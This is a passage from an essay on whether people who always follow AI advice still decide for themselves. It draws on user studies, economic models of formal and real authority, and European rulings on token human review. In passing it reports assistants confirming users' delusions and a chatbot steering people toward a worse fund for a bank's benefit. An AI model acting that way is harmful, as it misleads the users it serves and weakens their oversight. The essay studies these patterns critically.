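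That misperception poses a difficulty for procedural accounts of autonomy, which rely on a person's approval of her own habits. If someone believes she consults a chatbot for perspectives but mostly asks it for decisions, her approval doesn't apply to how she actually uses it.

The figures need some caution because the 52 donors, who already used AI regularly for personal matters and agreed to share the results, are not typical. The classification also depends on how requests are worded. "Should I take the job?" is quicker to type than a request for the considerations on each side, and a person who types it may want one more opinion to weigh against other people's.

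### When handing over a decision does harm

Anthropic, which makes the assistant Claude, can study use on a much larger scale. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.5 million Claude conversations from 12 to 19 December 2025. Two of its four authors worked at Anthropic and the other two at the University of Toronto.

They looked for what they call situational disempowerment. A person is disempowered to the extent that her beliefs about reality are inaccurate, her value judgments are not true to her values, or her actions do not fit her values. Their example is someone deciding whether to support a building project that would clear a forest. An assistant could mislead her into thinking the forest is scrubland, or press her into ranking economic needs above a forest she cares about. Or she might understand the facts and value the forest, but the public comment she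 asks the assistant to draft fails to express her view.

Sharma and colleagues count deference as disempowering only when it leads to false beliefs, inauthentic judgments or actions that do not fit the person's values. Children can therefore defer to their parents, and adults can choose to give someone else authority over them, without being disempowered. The definition treats lost skills the same way, so a sailor who can no longer navigate by the stars but has GPS is no less empowered. By this standard, Ruth remains empowered after agreeing to 100 recommendations, even if she stopped thinking around the tenth, provided that each one suits her values and she understands her situation. Someone who believes that governing one's life requires making the judgments oneself will find the standard too lenient.

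The researchers could not determine people's real values from transcripts, so they measured the *potential* for disempowerment. A Claude model rated each conversation's potential for distorted beliefs, value judgments and actions, from none to severe. Severe potential for distorted beliefs, such as when the AI confirms a user's delusion, appeared in 0.076% of conversations. At 100 million conversations a day, that would be 76,000. Severe potential for each of the other two was rarer but still appeared in more than one conversation in 10,000.

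The overall rates are low partly because about 40% of the Claude conversations were about software development, and fewer than 1% of those had moderate or severe potential of any type. The rate was roughly 5% in health and wellness and roughly 8% in relationships and lifestyle, which covers several of Ruth's questions.

Some users regretted sending a partner or relative a message that Claude had drafted. They returned to say "it wasn't me" or that they should have trusted their intuition. The researchers found signs of such actions in 0.018% of conversations. They consider this a lower limit, since people who regret taking a chatbot's advice may not go back and tell it.

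The severe rates are also weak evidence of how many people resemble Ruth. The model rated an action severe only if the user outsourced many decisions in different areas of life, much as Ruth did over her year. But the researchers examined each conversation separately. Ruth asked about her knee in one, her job in another and her partner in a third, and each alone could look like a request for help with a single decision.

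In a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential for distortion received a larger share of thumbs-up ratings than average, for all three types of distortion. Approval was also above average where users had adopted a false belief and acted on it, presumably because they still held the belief. It was well below average only where users showed signs of regret. People give a thumbs-up before they know how things turn out, a weakness it shares with the clicks and viewing time that recommender systems learn from.

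Developers use ratings to train models, so ratings could push assistants towards encouraging deference. Sharma and colleagues tested this with a preference model, software that predicts which of several answers people would prefer. The model chose among up to 32 answers to each prompt, and the prompts were designed to invite disempowering replies. It chose such replies about as often as they appeared in answers picked without it. This test suggests that training on preferences would neither make the problem much worse nor correct it. Among the rated conversations, those with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment became more common between late 2024 and late 2025. The researchers could not establish why, though a change in who submits ratings may be part of the reason.

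### Following advice that is wrong

A high rate of following AI advice doesn't by itself show too much trust, because following good advice is sensible. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, avoided this problem by using a model whose advice was nearly always wrong. In five experiments with 3,132 participants, they asked six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the turtle in the cartoon *Momo*. Participants could always decline to answer.

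In the third experiment, which measured the most, some participants could consult the model and others could not. Half of each group earned 10 cents for a correct answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one, and earned nothing for "I don't know."

| | No AI | AI available | No AI, money at stake | AI available, money at stake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Declined to answer | 17% | 1% | 21% | 2% |
| Answered correctly | 28% | 10% | 33% | 17% |
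| Confidence (0 to 100) | 29.6 | 75.9 | 37.7 | 73.5 |
| Times AI consulted, out of six | – | 5.44 | – | 4.93 |

The share of correct answers fell from 28% to 10% with the AI, so some participants must have given up an answer they knew or could have worked out. On these averages, a participant playing for money would lose about 8 cents over the six questions without the AI and about 38 cents with it.

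In the last experiment, the advice appeared on the screen without anyone asking for it, much as AI summaries now appear in search engines, and the result was nearly the same as in the earlier experiments. With no money at stake, the share of questions that people declined to answer fell from 35% to 1%, and the share they answered correctly fell from 27% to 7%.

Marcoccia and colleagues argue that this cannot be sensible delegation to a reliable tool, because the tool was unreliable, but the participants did not know that. A person may reasonably expect a chatbot to have better information about films than she has, and the researchers found that several leading models answered most of these questions correctly. Where no money was at stake, a wrong answer was also no worse for participants than "I don't know". The experiments do establish that people could not tell when the advice was bad,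 and that a fluent answer made them much more confident without good reason.

A ten-cent incentive changed their behaviour a little. They consulted the model less often and got more answers right, although the model's answers were the same as before. The incentive led some people to use their own judgment, so they had evidently kept the ability. People have no comparable reason to be careful if mistakes come to light only years later, as they might with Ruth's choice of job.

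Shaw and Nave, whose work Marcoccia and colleagues summarise, call a related pattern "cognitive surrender". They secretly varied whether an AI gave right or wrong answers. Participants who consulted it when it was wrong became less accurate and more confident. Neither payment for accuracy nor time pressure removed the effect.

AI advice can improve or worsen people's financial decisions. In *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making*, Greubel, Guhling and Herweg (2026) offered people two virtual index funds, one strictly better than the other. A chatbot that promoted the better fund raised the share of people who chose that fund by over 20 percentage points, and one that promoted the worse fund lowered that share by almost 30. Human advisers paid to persuade also influenced people's choices, but less. Some participants learned that the chatbot belonged to a bank that could profit from their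 decision, but this did not measurably reduce its influence, according to a University of Bayreuth press release (2026). Telling users that the company running an assistant has an interest in what they buy may therefore do little to protect them.

### When people hold out

Older research on advice found almost the opposite. In the usual experiment, a person makes an estimate, hears someone else's, and may then revise her own. The weight she gives to the advice is

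*w* = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

The weight a person gives to advice ranges from 0, if they ignore it, to 1, if they adopt it completely. Marcoccia and colleagues report that people typically move about a third of the way towards the advice, although they would be more accurate if they averaged their own estimate with the adviser's, which is a weight of one half. If Ruth thought £40,000 was a fair salary for a new job and an adviser suggested £46,000, she would settle on about £42,000. Other studies found that people were particularly reluctant to rely on algorithms, a tendency psychologists call algorithm aversion.

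In *Man vs. Machine*, Stradi and Verdickt (2024) report four experiments with 3,600 Americans, who were paid according to their performance. Participants revised their expectations of investment returns when they saw an analyst's forecast, but revised them less if the analyst had used AI, because they found the forecast less credible.

Researchers at City St George's, University of London, got a different result by measuring people's preference for an adviser separately from the adviser's influence on them. A Ukrainian news report of November 2026, Ракурс's *Неприязнь до штучного інтелекту не зменшує його впливу на людей* ("Dislike of artificial intelligence does not reduce its influence on people"), describes their experiments with more than 1,250 participants, who first said whether they would rather have a human or an AI adviser. Most chose the human. They then made an investment decision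 with real money at stake, received advice from a randomly chosen adviser, and could change their decision. AI advice influenced them as much as human advice did. Musso and Kappes (2023) used a similar method in two earlier experiments at the same university, with 138 and 578 people who played up to 32 rounds of an investment game.

A person who says she distrusts AI may still do what it suggests. This does not fully explain Stradi and Verdickt's result, in which lower credibility did reduce the influence. Their participants saw a labelled forecast, while a chatbot like the one in the Bayreuth experiment can explain its advice and answer objections. How much people think they already know probably matters too. Someone with an opinion about the stock market can weigh a forecast against it, but hardly anyone has an opinion about a cartoon turtle. Stradi and Verdickt's study is also two years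 older than the other two, and people have used chatbots a great deal since. None of the experiments varied all of these factors, so their relative importance is uncertain.

People can also discount advice and still follow it. Suppose Ruth thinks there is a 55% chance that surgery is the better treatment for her knee, and the assistant puts it at 20%. If she moves only a third of the way towards the assistant's estimate, she ends up at about 43% and chooses physiotherapy. A researcher who asked about her estimate would conclude that she had largely kept her own view, while one who asked about her treatment would record that she followed the advice. When someone leans only slightly towards one of two options, giving the advice even modest weight can change their choice.

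### How close is this to always following?

The 75.6% in the British trial is not enough to predict how many people would follow every recommendation in a long series. If everyone had that chance of following each piece of advice, independent of their earlier decisions, about 6% would follow ten recommendations in a row, and fewer than one in a trillion would follow 100. But the average would be the same if three-quarters of people followed everything and the rest followed nothing, and users like Ruth would then be common. Luettgau and colleagues asked each person about one conversation, so their data are consistent with either possibility.

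A following rate also includes cases where the advice matched what the person already planned to do. With the success rates imagined earlier for Ruth and her assistant, their choices would match about 64 times in 100 even if she never read its advice. Some of the 75.6% must be agreement of this kind, but probably not all of it, because participants were more likely to follow advice they had found surprising. The researchers did not vary surprise experimentally, so they cannot say that it caused people to follow the advice.

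People come closer to always consulting AI than to always following its advice. In the film experiment, participants with no money at stake consulted the AI on an average of 5.44 out of six questions, or 91%. In the British trial, younger people and those with more experience of chatbots were more likely to follow the advice, and in the donated chat histories, people asked for decisions more often as the years passed. Both findings suggest that people are becoming more like Ruth, although the first is only a correlation and the second comes from 52 people.

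On average, people fall well short of doing everything an AI system advises, and even small sums of money make them more independent. But a minority, such as the users who sent Claude's drafts to their partners word for word, may nearly always follow the advice in at least some part of their lives. To measure that minority, researchers would have to observe the same people over many decisions and record what each intended to do before seeing the advice.

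## If a person keeps the final say but always agrees, who has decided?

Ruth could have refused any of her assistant's 100 recommendations. If having the final say makes a decision hers, she made all 100. But a company's directors also have the final say over its managers, and directors who approve everything that reaches them do not obviously run the company. Economists modeled this situation in the 1990s, and their model applies to Ruth's case with few changes.

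### Formal and real authority

Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, distinguish formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over the decision. Shareholders have formal authority over a board of directors, and the board has it over the top executives, but both often approve whatever is proposed to them. A boss can always reverse a subordinate's decision, but she will hold back if he knows much more than she does and wants roughly the same things, because overruling him blindly might lead to something worse. It is then rational for her to "rubber-stamp" his proposal, which gives him real authority without any formal authority.

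Ruth can take the boss's place in the model and her assistant the subordinate's. In the simplest version, a choice has two options worth considering. One gives Ruth a benefit of *B* and the other gives her nothing, but she cannot tell them apart without investigating. Three probabilities describe the situation:

- *E* is the chance that Ruth has checked, meaning that she has found out for herself which option is best for her.
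- *e* is the chance that the assistant is informed about the options. If it is not, it recommends nothing.
- *α* is the chance that the option the assistant favours is also the one Ruth would prefer.

If Ruth has checked, she takes her own best option whatever the assistant recommends. If she has not checked and the assistant is informed, she accepts its recommendation. So although Ruth has all the formal authority, the assistant controls the result with probability (1 − *E*)*e*, which measures its real authority.

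Checking takes time and effort. Suppose it costs her *BE*²/2, so that each extra bit of checking costs more than the last. Her expected benefit after this cost is:

*U* = *EB* + (1 − *E*)*eαB* − *BE*²/2

Slightly more checking gains her *B*(1 − *eα*) per unit, because it helps only where the assistant would have failed her. It costs her *BE* per unit. She does best where the two are equal:

*E* = 1 − *eα*

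The better the assistant, the less she checks. With *e* at 0.9, the results for a mediocre match and a close one are:

| | *α* = 0.5 | *α* = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|
| Choices Ruth checks | 55% | 14.5% |
| Choices the assistant controls | 40.5% | 77% |
| Recommendations she refuses | 27.5% | 0.7% |
| Unsuitable recommendations she accepts, out of all recommendations | 22.5% | 4.3% |
| Her expected benefit after costs | 0.60*B* | 0.87*B* |

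She refuses a recommendation only if she has checked it and it does not suit her, which happens with probability *E*(1 − *α*). When the match is close, this is less than 1%, and she has a 48% chance of accepting 100 recommendations in a row. A sensible person with a good adviser could easily have had a year like Ruth's, so laziness or dependence is not needed to explain it. With the good adviser, she is also better off than with the mediocre one, even though she controls far less. If she checked everything, the effort would reduce her expected benefit to 0.50*B*.

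These results depend on some strong assumptions. In the model, Ruth either checks a recommendation fully or not at all, but in the real decision about her knee she might half-understand the evidence. The model also assumes that an unsuitable recommendation brings her no benefit but does her no harm. If it could do serious harm, she would have reason to check more. Finally, the effort of checking rises in proportion to *B*, which is why the formula doesn't depend on the stakes. If investigating a job took no more effort than investigating a restaurant, she would check the job more often.

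Ruth also knows *e* and *α*, but real users probably don't, given how readily people accepted wrong answers in the film experiments. If she believed *α* was 0.95 when it was really 0.5, she would still check only 14.5% of her choices. She would then accept unsuitable advice in about 43 of every 100 recommendations. She could discover her mistake from the few she did check, since about half of them would not suit her.

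The subordinate in the original model benefits when his favourite project goes ahead, and he puts in less work if he expects his boss to overrule him. Aghion and Tirole see this as a main reason for giving subordinates formal authority as well. Software does not put in less work when a user rejects its advice, so Ruth has no such reason to give up her veto. But the company behind the assistant has its own interests, and if it lets them affect the recommendations, *α* falls.

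### When the adviser is an AI

*The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence* (Athey, Bryan and Gans, 2020) adapts the model to a firm with an employee and an AI. The AI finds the firm's best option with probability *k*, at no extra cost. The employee has to work to learn about the options, and succeeds with probability *h*. The firm decides which has the final say.

Suppose effort *h* reduces the employee's payoff by *h*²/2 and his favourite option is worth 1 to him. If the AI has the final say, he chooses *h* = 1 − *k*, because his work matters only when the AI finds nothing. If he has the final say, he chooses *h* = 1 − *βk*, where *β* is how much the AI's choice is worth to him, which has the same form as Ruth's formula. Having the final say therefore makes people try harder than they would under AI authority, but they still try less as the AI improves. With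 *β* at 0.95, improving the AI from *k* = 0.5 to *k* = 0.9 cuts the employee's effort from 52.5% to 14.5%. Athey and colleagues describe this as the temptation to "fall asleep at the wheel".

A firm may therefore prefer a less reliable AI. In this example, the firm and the employee want exactly the same thing, and without an AI the employee finds the best option every time. If the firm brings in an AI that finds it half the time and gives the AI the final say, the employee halves his effort, and together they find the best option only 75% of the time. Athey and colleagues suggest that a firm might limit an AI's reliability, or even bias it against the employee's interests, to keep him alert. They offer no data on whether people respond this way.

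Ruth has no similar reason to want a worse assistant. The employee saves himself effort and the firm bears the loss, but Ruth gets both the saving and the loss. With the costs assumed above, her expected benefit is *B*(1 + *e*²*α*²)/2, which always rises as the assistant improves. If she loses anything by handing over real authority, it must be something other than the benefit included in the model.

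### Three people who always agree

Suppose Amir, Beth and Carl each receive 100 good recommendations and accept them all, so each has an agreement rate of 100%. Amir works through every recommendation before he agrees. Beth thoroughly examines ten chosen at random, and would check the rest if she found a bad one. Carl accepts everything without reading it.

If one of the 100 recommendations had been bad, Amir would have refused it, Beth would have had a one-in-ten chance of catching it, and Carl would have accepted it. If 20 had been bad, Beth would have had about a 90% chance of finding at least one. Amir made each decision himself, while Carl approved every recommendation without deciding anything. Beth still controls whether she keeps relying on the assistant, but she would probably miss a single bad recommendation. She would do better to check every choice she cannot undo and sample only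 the others.

An agreement rate can also be high because the person is too busy to disagree. Aghion and Tirole extend their model to a boss with *m* subordinates, where her cost of checking depends on how much she checks in total. With the same cost function as before, she checks each proposal with probability (1 − *eα*)/*m*. An official who handles 38 cases at a time, using software whose recommendations suit her purposes only half the time, would refuse 0.7% of them. Ruth refuses the same share from an excellent assistant, but about half of what the official approves is unsuitable. Urgency can also raise the agreement rate, because every hour spent checking delays the benefit. In Aghion and Tirole's model of an urgent decision, a boss who trusts her subordinate enough approves his proposal without checking.

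A perfect record of agreement can even be a sign of the person's own power. Aghion and Tirole warn that anyone who counts overrulings has to allow for self-censorship, because a subordinate won't propose a favourite project if he knows the boss will reject it. If Ruth once refused every job that would take her far from her mother, and the assistant stopped recommending such jobs, her later agreement partly reflects those earlier refusals, which an observer who saw only the later months would miss.

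Frequent disagreement doesn't prove much either. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) recommends checking how often reviewers reject or correct a system's output, but adds that a high correction rate is not necessarily desirable. It recommends considering these figures alongside the time reviewers spend and a close study of individual cases. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) suggests auditing a sample of the agreements. Such an audit could expose Carl, whose approvals would take seconds and come with no reasons, but it would find less evidence to distinguish his approvals from the ones Beth gave without reading.

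### Would the person have refused, and could they have noticed?

Amir and Carl differ in how they would have responded to a recommendation that neither of them received. To find out whether someone who always agrees still decides, we therefore have to ask whether they could have recognized a bad recommendation and would have refused it.

"Bad" here has to mean bad by the person's own judgments and values, as she would apply them if she understood the options. If it meant mistaken by some outside standard, the test would measure how wise she is rather than whether she decides for herself, since people can decide for themselves and still decide badly.

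To reject a bad recommendation, a person must be able to see what is wrong with it and be willing to refuse. A timid patient may realise that an operation conflicts with what she wants and agree to it anyway. A stubborn patient may be willing to refuse any surgeon, but accept an unsuitable operation because nothing she has read or heard reveals the problem.

*Designing Human-AI Collaborative Science* (2026) sets similar conditions for scientists who approve an AI's proposals. Approval is substantive only if the scientist can inspect the evidence and objections, ask for further checks, and in practice override the recommendation or refer it to someone else. Otherwise the approval risks becoming a formality, and the scientist may take the blame for results she could not control. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) describes how a person can be part of a process without controlling it,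 because she may see too little, arrive too late, have no practical way to check the work, or lack the authority to stop it.

Even people who are trying to find errors miss them. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three user studies of how people check an AI agent that carries out tasks on a computer. With the existing display, which listed the agent's steps with summaries in between, participants missed small errors that had significant effects. A person who can review a long record of what a system did may therefore still be unlikely to notice its mistakes. Explanations do not reliably solve this either, since *Designing Human-AI Collaborative Science* reports that neither explanations nor confidence scores have consistently improved how people and AI perform together.

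Omissions, such as the knee treatments that Ruth's assistant left out, are even harder to notice, so Ruth might pass the test for the recommendations she saw but fail it for the list they came from. *Behavioural feasible set* (2026) applies the idea of real authority to managers in a similar position. A system that proposes the options and frames the trade-offs between them can gain real authority even though the managers still formally sign off.

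### Agreeing without being influenced

A person can also agree with a recommendation that made no difference to her. McLaughlin and Spiess (2024), in *Designing Algorithmic Recommendations to Achieve Human–AI Complementarity*, separate agreement from influence by considering what someone would choose if the system recommended nothing. They call this the person's active decision. Four types of response are then possible for a manager whose software recommends hiring or rejecting an applicant:

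- A manager who *ignores* the software makes her active decision whatever it recommends.
- One who *complies* hires if the software recommends hiring and rejects if it recommends rejecting.
- One who *defies* it does the opposite of whatever it recommends.
- One who *changes* reverses her active decision whenever she gets a recommendation, regardless of which one.

McLaughlin and Spiess set the last two aside because they are hard to explain unless the software or the manager's incentives are badly designed. Among the others, a recommendation changes the decision only when the manager complies with it and would otherwise have chosen differently. In principle, Ruth could have ignored all 100 recommendations and still matched every one. If she would have made 70 of the choices the same way without advice, the assistant changed at most 30.

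A record of what Ruth did cannot show which of these happened. Researchers could record her intentions beforehand, which *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* also suggests as a way to keep human oversight real. They could also withhold recommendations at random and compare the results.

McLaughlin and Spiess also tested how following advice relates to deciding well. They asked 1,083 people to decide whether to hire each of 25 imaginary applicants, with a chance of a $2 bonus for a correct decision. Participants knew which role each applicant wanted, while the software had only the applicant's personality type. All the applicants for engineering roles were good, as were 60% of those for sales and 40% of those for communications. One version of the software recommended whichever decision was most often right for each personality type. Another left out the engineering applicants,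 since people would presumably hire them anyway, and based its recommendations on the two harder roles.

| Recommendations | Correct decisions | Departures from the advice |
|---|---|---|
| None | 69.5% | – |
| Most often right across all roles | 76.2% | 19.7% |
| Most often right for sales and communications | 81.6% | 25.6% |

Decisions were better in the group that went against the advice more often, largely because its members correctly overrode the software on engineers. But people who received the first kind of advice went against it about a fifth of the time and did no better than if they had always followed it. In the game, it was also unusually clear when a person knew more than the software, because participants could consult a chart showing which combinations of role and personality were good, whereas Ruth has no such chart for her career.

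### When refusing costs more than agreeing

Someone may notice a bad recommendation and still follow it because refusing has become difficult. *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines* (2026) compares two workplaces that use the same recommendations. In one, staff can question them and a manager decides whether to adopt them. In the other, the recommendations become default assignments, and employees must justify overriding them. Even if the software is identical, the organisation's rules give it more authority in the second workplace.

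*Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences* (McLaughlin and Spiess, 2022) models how such a default changes decisions. A judge has to detain or release a defendant. Suppose wrongly detaining someone and wrongly releasing someone are equally bad, with a loss of 1 each. The judge should then release anyone whose risk of absconding or committing a crime is at most 50%. Now suppose a wrongful release carries an extra loss of 2 for the judge if the software had recommended detention, because it leads to an audit or bad publicity. When the software recommends detention, he will release the defendant only if the risk is at most 1/(1 + 1 + 2), or 25%.

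A judge might consider everything, including what the software's recommendation reveals, and put a defendant's risk at 35%. He believes he should release the defendant, but he follows the recommendation and detains him. The software has changed the consequences he would face for a mistake without persuading him of anything. Under the counterfactual test, he would notice a wrong recommendation but would not refuse it.

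McLaughlin and Spiess prove that when this extra penalty rises, people follow recommendations at least as often, and the quality of their decisions stays the same or falls. In some settings any recommendation is worse than none, which could not happen without the penalty if the judge used the information correctly. They suggest, as one remedy, that the software recommend nothing when it is uncertain. This throws away some information but leaves the judge free to act on what he knows. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* mentions another possible remedy, requiring a written reason for agreeing as well as for disagreeing, so that agreeing is no longer the easier choice.

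Nobody audits Ruth, but she may still find it harder to refuse the assistant's advice than to follow it. The judge model also covers people who feel a loss more strongly when they have departed from a recommendation. If she refuses the advice and her knee gets worse, she may blame herself in a way she would not if she had followed it. And if the assistant has already booked the appointment, she has to cancel it to refuse.

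### Deciding once to defer

A defender of Ruth can object that it is a mistake to focus on single recommendations. Perhaps in January she compared the assistant's past suggestions with her own choices, concluded that it chose better, and resolved to follow it for a year. She then made one decision that covered the other 100. An investor who hands her savings to a fund manager does much the same, and nobody thinks she has lost control of her money just because she does not approve each trade.

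The economics of authority offers the defender some support. Aghion and Tirole quote Herbert Simon's definition, under which a boss has authority over a worker if the worker lets the boss choose what the worker does, within an "area of acceptance". They also distinguish rubber-stamping from voluntarily giving up authority over minor matters. A boss who wants to encourage her staff may let a project go ahead even though she knows she would have picked a different one, but she would step in if the matter were important.

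The objection does show that a person can decide without judging every case. The philosopher Joseph Raz argued that deference can be justified when it helps a person act on the reasons that already apply to her. But Ruth's resolution in January only settles who decided in January. She was still in charge in December only if she could have reversed it in between, and a right to reverse it is not enough if she could not have used it in practice.

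Aghion and Tirole describe a similar arrangement, contingent delegation, in which a subordinate acts without prior approval and the boss can stop him afterwards at a cost. She does so only when the matter is worth more than the cost. Suppose taking back a decision from the assistant would gain Ruth £100 in some cases and £1,000 in others. If it costs her £400 in time and trouble, she will let the small mistakes stand and correct the large ones. Now suppose the cost rises to £1,200 because the assistant runs her accounts, calendar and correspondence, and she no longer knows how they fit together. She will then correct neither, although she still has the same right to take decisions back.

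Ruth's own abilities affect how much she would lose by switching the assistant off. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) cites a warning by Mei and Weber that systems which spare people mental effort may weaken the abilities people need to oversee them. The warning includes no measure of how quickly a person would lose the ability to choose jobs or treatments alone. If Ruth did lose it, she could still switch the assistant off, but her own judgment would be worse than it was in January.

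She would also need evidence that something was wrong. An investor who doesn't understand her manager's trades can still judge him by comparing her returns with the market's. Ruth can judge the assistant by its results for groceries and perhaps for restaurants. But she will never see how her life would have gone with the partner she left, and if she asks the assistant whether following it has served her well, she is relying on the adviser she means to assess. She therefore keeps authority over some areas of her life and much less over others, even though she made one standing decision for all of them.

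### A president who cannot check

Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, described an extreme case at a banking conference on 22 July 2025. The Federal Reserve's *Transcript of Integrated Review of the Capital Framework for Large Banks Conference* (2025) records him asking what happens if a US president "cannot do better than following ChatGPT-7's recommendation but can't really understand it either", referring to a hypothetical future version of OpenAI's ChatGPT. He imagined handing over OpenAI to it in the same way. He said that following the system might be right in any individual case, but that society would have transferred a significant part of its decision-making to something people do not fully understand.

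He presented this as one of three ways AI could go badly wrong, and said a smaller version had already begun. He said some young people tell ChatGPT everything and do whatever it says, and he called this "really common" without giving figures. It felt bad and dangerous to him, even if the advice was better than any human therapist's.

In the model of authority, checking takes the president so much effort that *E* is close to zero, and the system has nearly all the real authority. The president can still say no, but has no basis for choosing when. Altman compared this to chess. After IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov, a human and a computer playing together were briefly better than either alone. Then the computers improved until the human only made the team worse, because the human did not understand what was going on. A president who vetoed one recommendation in ten at random, to prove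 that a human was in charge, would agree less often but have no more control.

However, presidents already depend on advice they cannot fully understand. Aghion and Tirole observe that a president controls only a small number of the executive branch's decisions. A president who cannot assess a vaccine can ask scientists who can, and can set one group of advisers against another. *Behavioural feasible set* describes Dewatripont and Tirole's economic argument for using competing advisers, which is that advocates supply selective information but competition between them keeps the selectivity in check. The person with formal authority does not have to notice a bad recommendation personally, as long as someone who answers to them does. In Altman's example, no human adviser could notice one. A rival AI might, but if the two systems disagreed, the president would have to choose between them without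 understanding either.

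## What do courts and regulators count as a real human decision?

Banks, employers and public offices often use software to judge people and leave the final decision to a member of staff. European courts have had to decide when that person is really making a decision. They mainly apply Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's principal law on personal data. The article, reproduced in EdLaw's *Automated individual decision-making*, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. Refusing someone a loan or cutting off a driver's access to work can have such an effect.

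Ireland's Data Protection Commission lists three exceptions to the right in *Your rights in relation to automated decision making, including profiling*: the person has expressly consented, the decision is necessary for a contract, or a law authorises it. Even then, the organisation must protect the person's interests, for instance by letting them ask for a human to step in.

### The word "solely"

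If a bank's software refuses 1,000 loan applications a day and sends the refusals itself, Article 22 applies. The bank could instead pay an employee to click "confirm" on each refusal, which at ten seconds per click would take less than three hours a day. On a literal reading, the decisions would then no longer rest solely on automated processing. The applicants would lose their protection even though the employee's authority was only formal and the software still determined the outcomes.

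In joint guidelines of 2018, the EU's data protection regulators wrote that an organisation cannot avoid Article 22 of the GDPR by "fabricating human involvement". They said that having someone routinely apply a computer's profile without influencing the result does not count. The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data. The lawyer Thomas Helbing writes in his guide, *Automated individual decision-making (Article 22 GDPR)*, that the underlying purpose is to protect people from becoming "the mere object of a machine decision".

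Carl, who approved 100 recommendations without reading them, would fail this standard if he worked at the bank, and Amir, who worked through them all, would pass. Beth is harder to place, because her ten thorough checks help the bank test its software but do nothing for the 90 applicants whose files she did not open. Since Article 22 protects each applicant separately, checking a sample is probably not enough, even though it may be a sensible way for Beth to manage her own affairs.

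### When a score is the decision

A bank can also buy the automated part of a decision from another company. SCHUFA, Germany's best-known credit agency, calculates a score that predicts whether a person will repay a loan, and lenders use it to decide on applications. According to Thomas Helbing's *CJEU, judgment of 7 December 2023, C-634/21, SCHUFA Holding (Scoring)*, a consumer who was refused credit because of such a score asked SCHUFA to explain the logic behind it and to erase data. SCHUFA described its method only in general terms and treated the details as a trade secret. The data protection authority of the German state of Hesse took no further action, so the consumer went to court against the state. The case reached the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), which gives binding interpretations of EU law, as *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023).

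SCHUFA argued that it only supplied a number and that the lenders made the decisions. The administrative court in Wiesbaden therefore asked the CJEU whether calculating the score could already be a decision under Article 22 if the lender "draws strongly" on it (quoted in GRC World Forums' *This EU Court Case Could Expand the GDPR's 'Automated Decision-Making' Rules*). The CJEU answered yes. Verfassungsblog's *To Score Is to Decide* (2023) notes that the court had never interpreted Article 22 before.

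The Court reasoned mainly that any other answer would leave a gap. If only the bank's refusal were a decision, the applicant could not demand an explanation from SCHUFA, because SCHUFA would have made no decision, and the bank could not give one, because it did not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score. Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors* quotes the Court's concern about "a risk of circumventing Article 22" and the factual finding on which the ruling depends, that an insufficient score leads to refusal "in almost all cases".

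The Court thus focused on what usually happens after a low score rather than on who signs the refusal. This is close to treating a system as the decision-maker when people always follow it. But a careful loan officer could agree with the scores as often as a careless one, so "draws strongly" must mean more than "usually agrees with". The Court set no percentage and no method for telling the two apart.

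A court does limited harm if it wrongly treats a credit score as a decision, since this usually lets the applicant demand an explanation and contest the result, whereas the opposite mistake leaves the applicant with nobody to ask. The ruling did not outlaw credit scores. Michalsons, a law firm, notes that the CJEU sent the case back to the court in Wiesbaden to settle whether an exemption in German law allows this kind of scoring.

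### Uber's Risk team

Eight months earlier, on 4 April 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal had ruled on human reviewers at Uber. Four drivers whose accounts Uber had deactivated for suspected fraud had asked for their data and an explanation of the automated decision-making. The GDPR entitles people to meaningful information about the logic of decisions that fall under Article 22, so the drivers' claim to that explanation depended on whether a human had really made the decision.

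Uber answered that employees in its Risk team reviewed the software's signals before it deactivated anyone. Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights* reports that the court found these reviews were, on the facts, "only a symbolic act". WageIndicator's *April 2023*, one of two summaries in its database of labour rulings, reports that Uber said its Risk team frequently contacted drivers and made the final decision after a conversation, but gave the court no examples. BDK Advokati's *Uber judgment*, a law firm's commentary, concludes from the case that the person who intervenes must have the authority and competence to change the outcome, much as the regulators had written in 2018.

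In a parallel case against the ride-hailing company Ola, drivers asked about a "fraud probability score", an "earning profile" and the allocation of journeys (WageIndicator, *April 2023*). Here too, the court found that the company had made automated decisions that significantly affected the drivers. A score that reduces the number of rides someone gets can cost them a good part of their income even if no one dismisses them.

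Uber claimed that people had made the decisions, so it had to back up that claim. It could have done so with notes of a conversation or cases in which a reviewer disagreed with the software. The court did not need to show that the Risk team was careless. Putting the burden on Uber matters because drivers cannot see what happens inside the company. The court also held that trade secrets did not justify withholding everything.

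The drivers won information, but the rulings did not restore anyone's account. BDK Advokati reports that Uber had wrongly rejected the requests of three of the four drivers, while the fourth had not sufficiently shown a violation. In October 2023, a court found that Uber had still not done what the appeal judges ordered.

### British and European tests compared

The United Kingdom kept the GDPR in its own law after leaving the EU, but the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 with new Articles 22A to 22D. Under Article 22A, a decision rests solely on automated processing if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone applying the test must consider, among other things, how far the decision was reached by profiling, meaning the automated evaluation of a person's characteristics. The Act does not define "meaningful" further, but a minister can make regulations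 about what does and does not count as meaningful involvement.

British statute thus has a counterpart to the regulators' warning against token reviewers. But the same Act relaxes the rule the test applies to. Organisations may now generally take significant decisions by software alone, with stricter limits mainly where the decision uses sensitive data, such as health data. They must tell the person about the decision and let the person comment on it, obtain human intervention and contest it. A British company therefore has less to gain from inventing a reviewer than an EU company has. Doing so would let it avoid these safeguards, but the law usually allows it to automate the decision without a reviewer.

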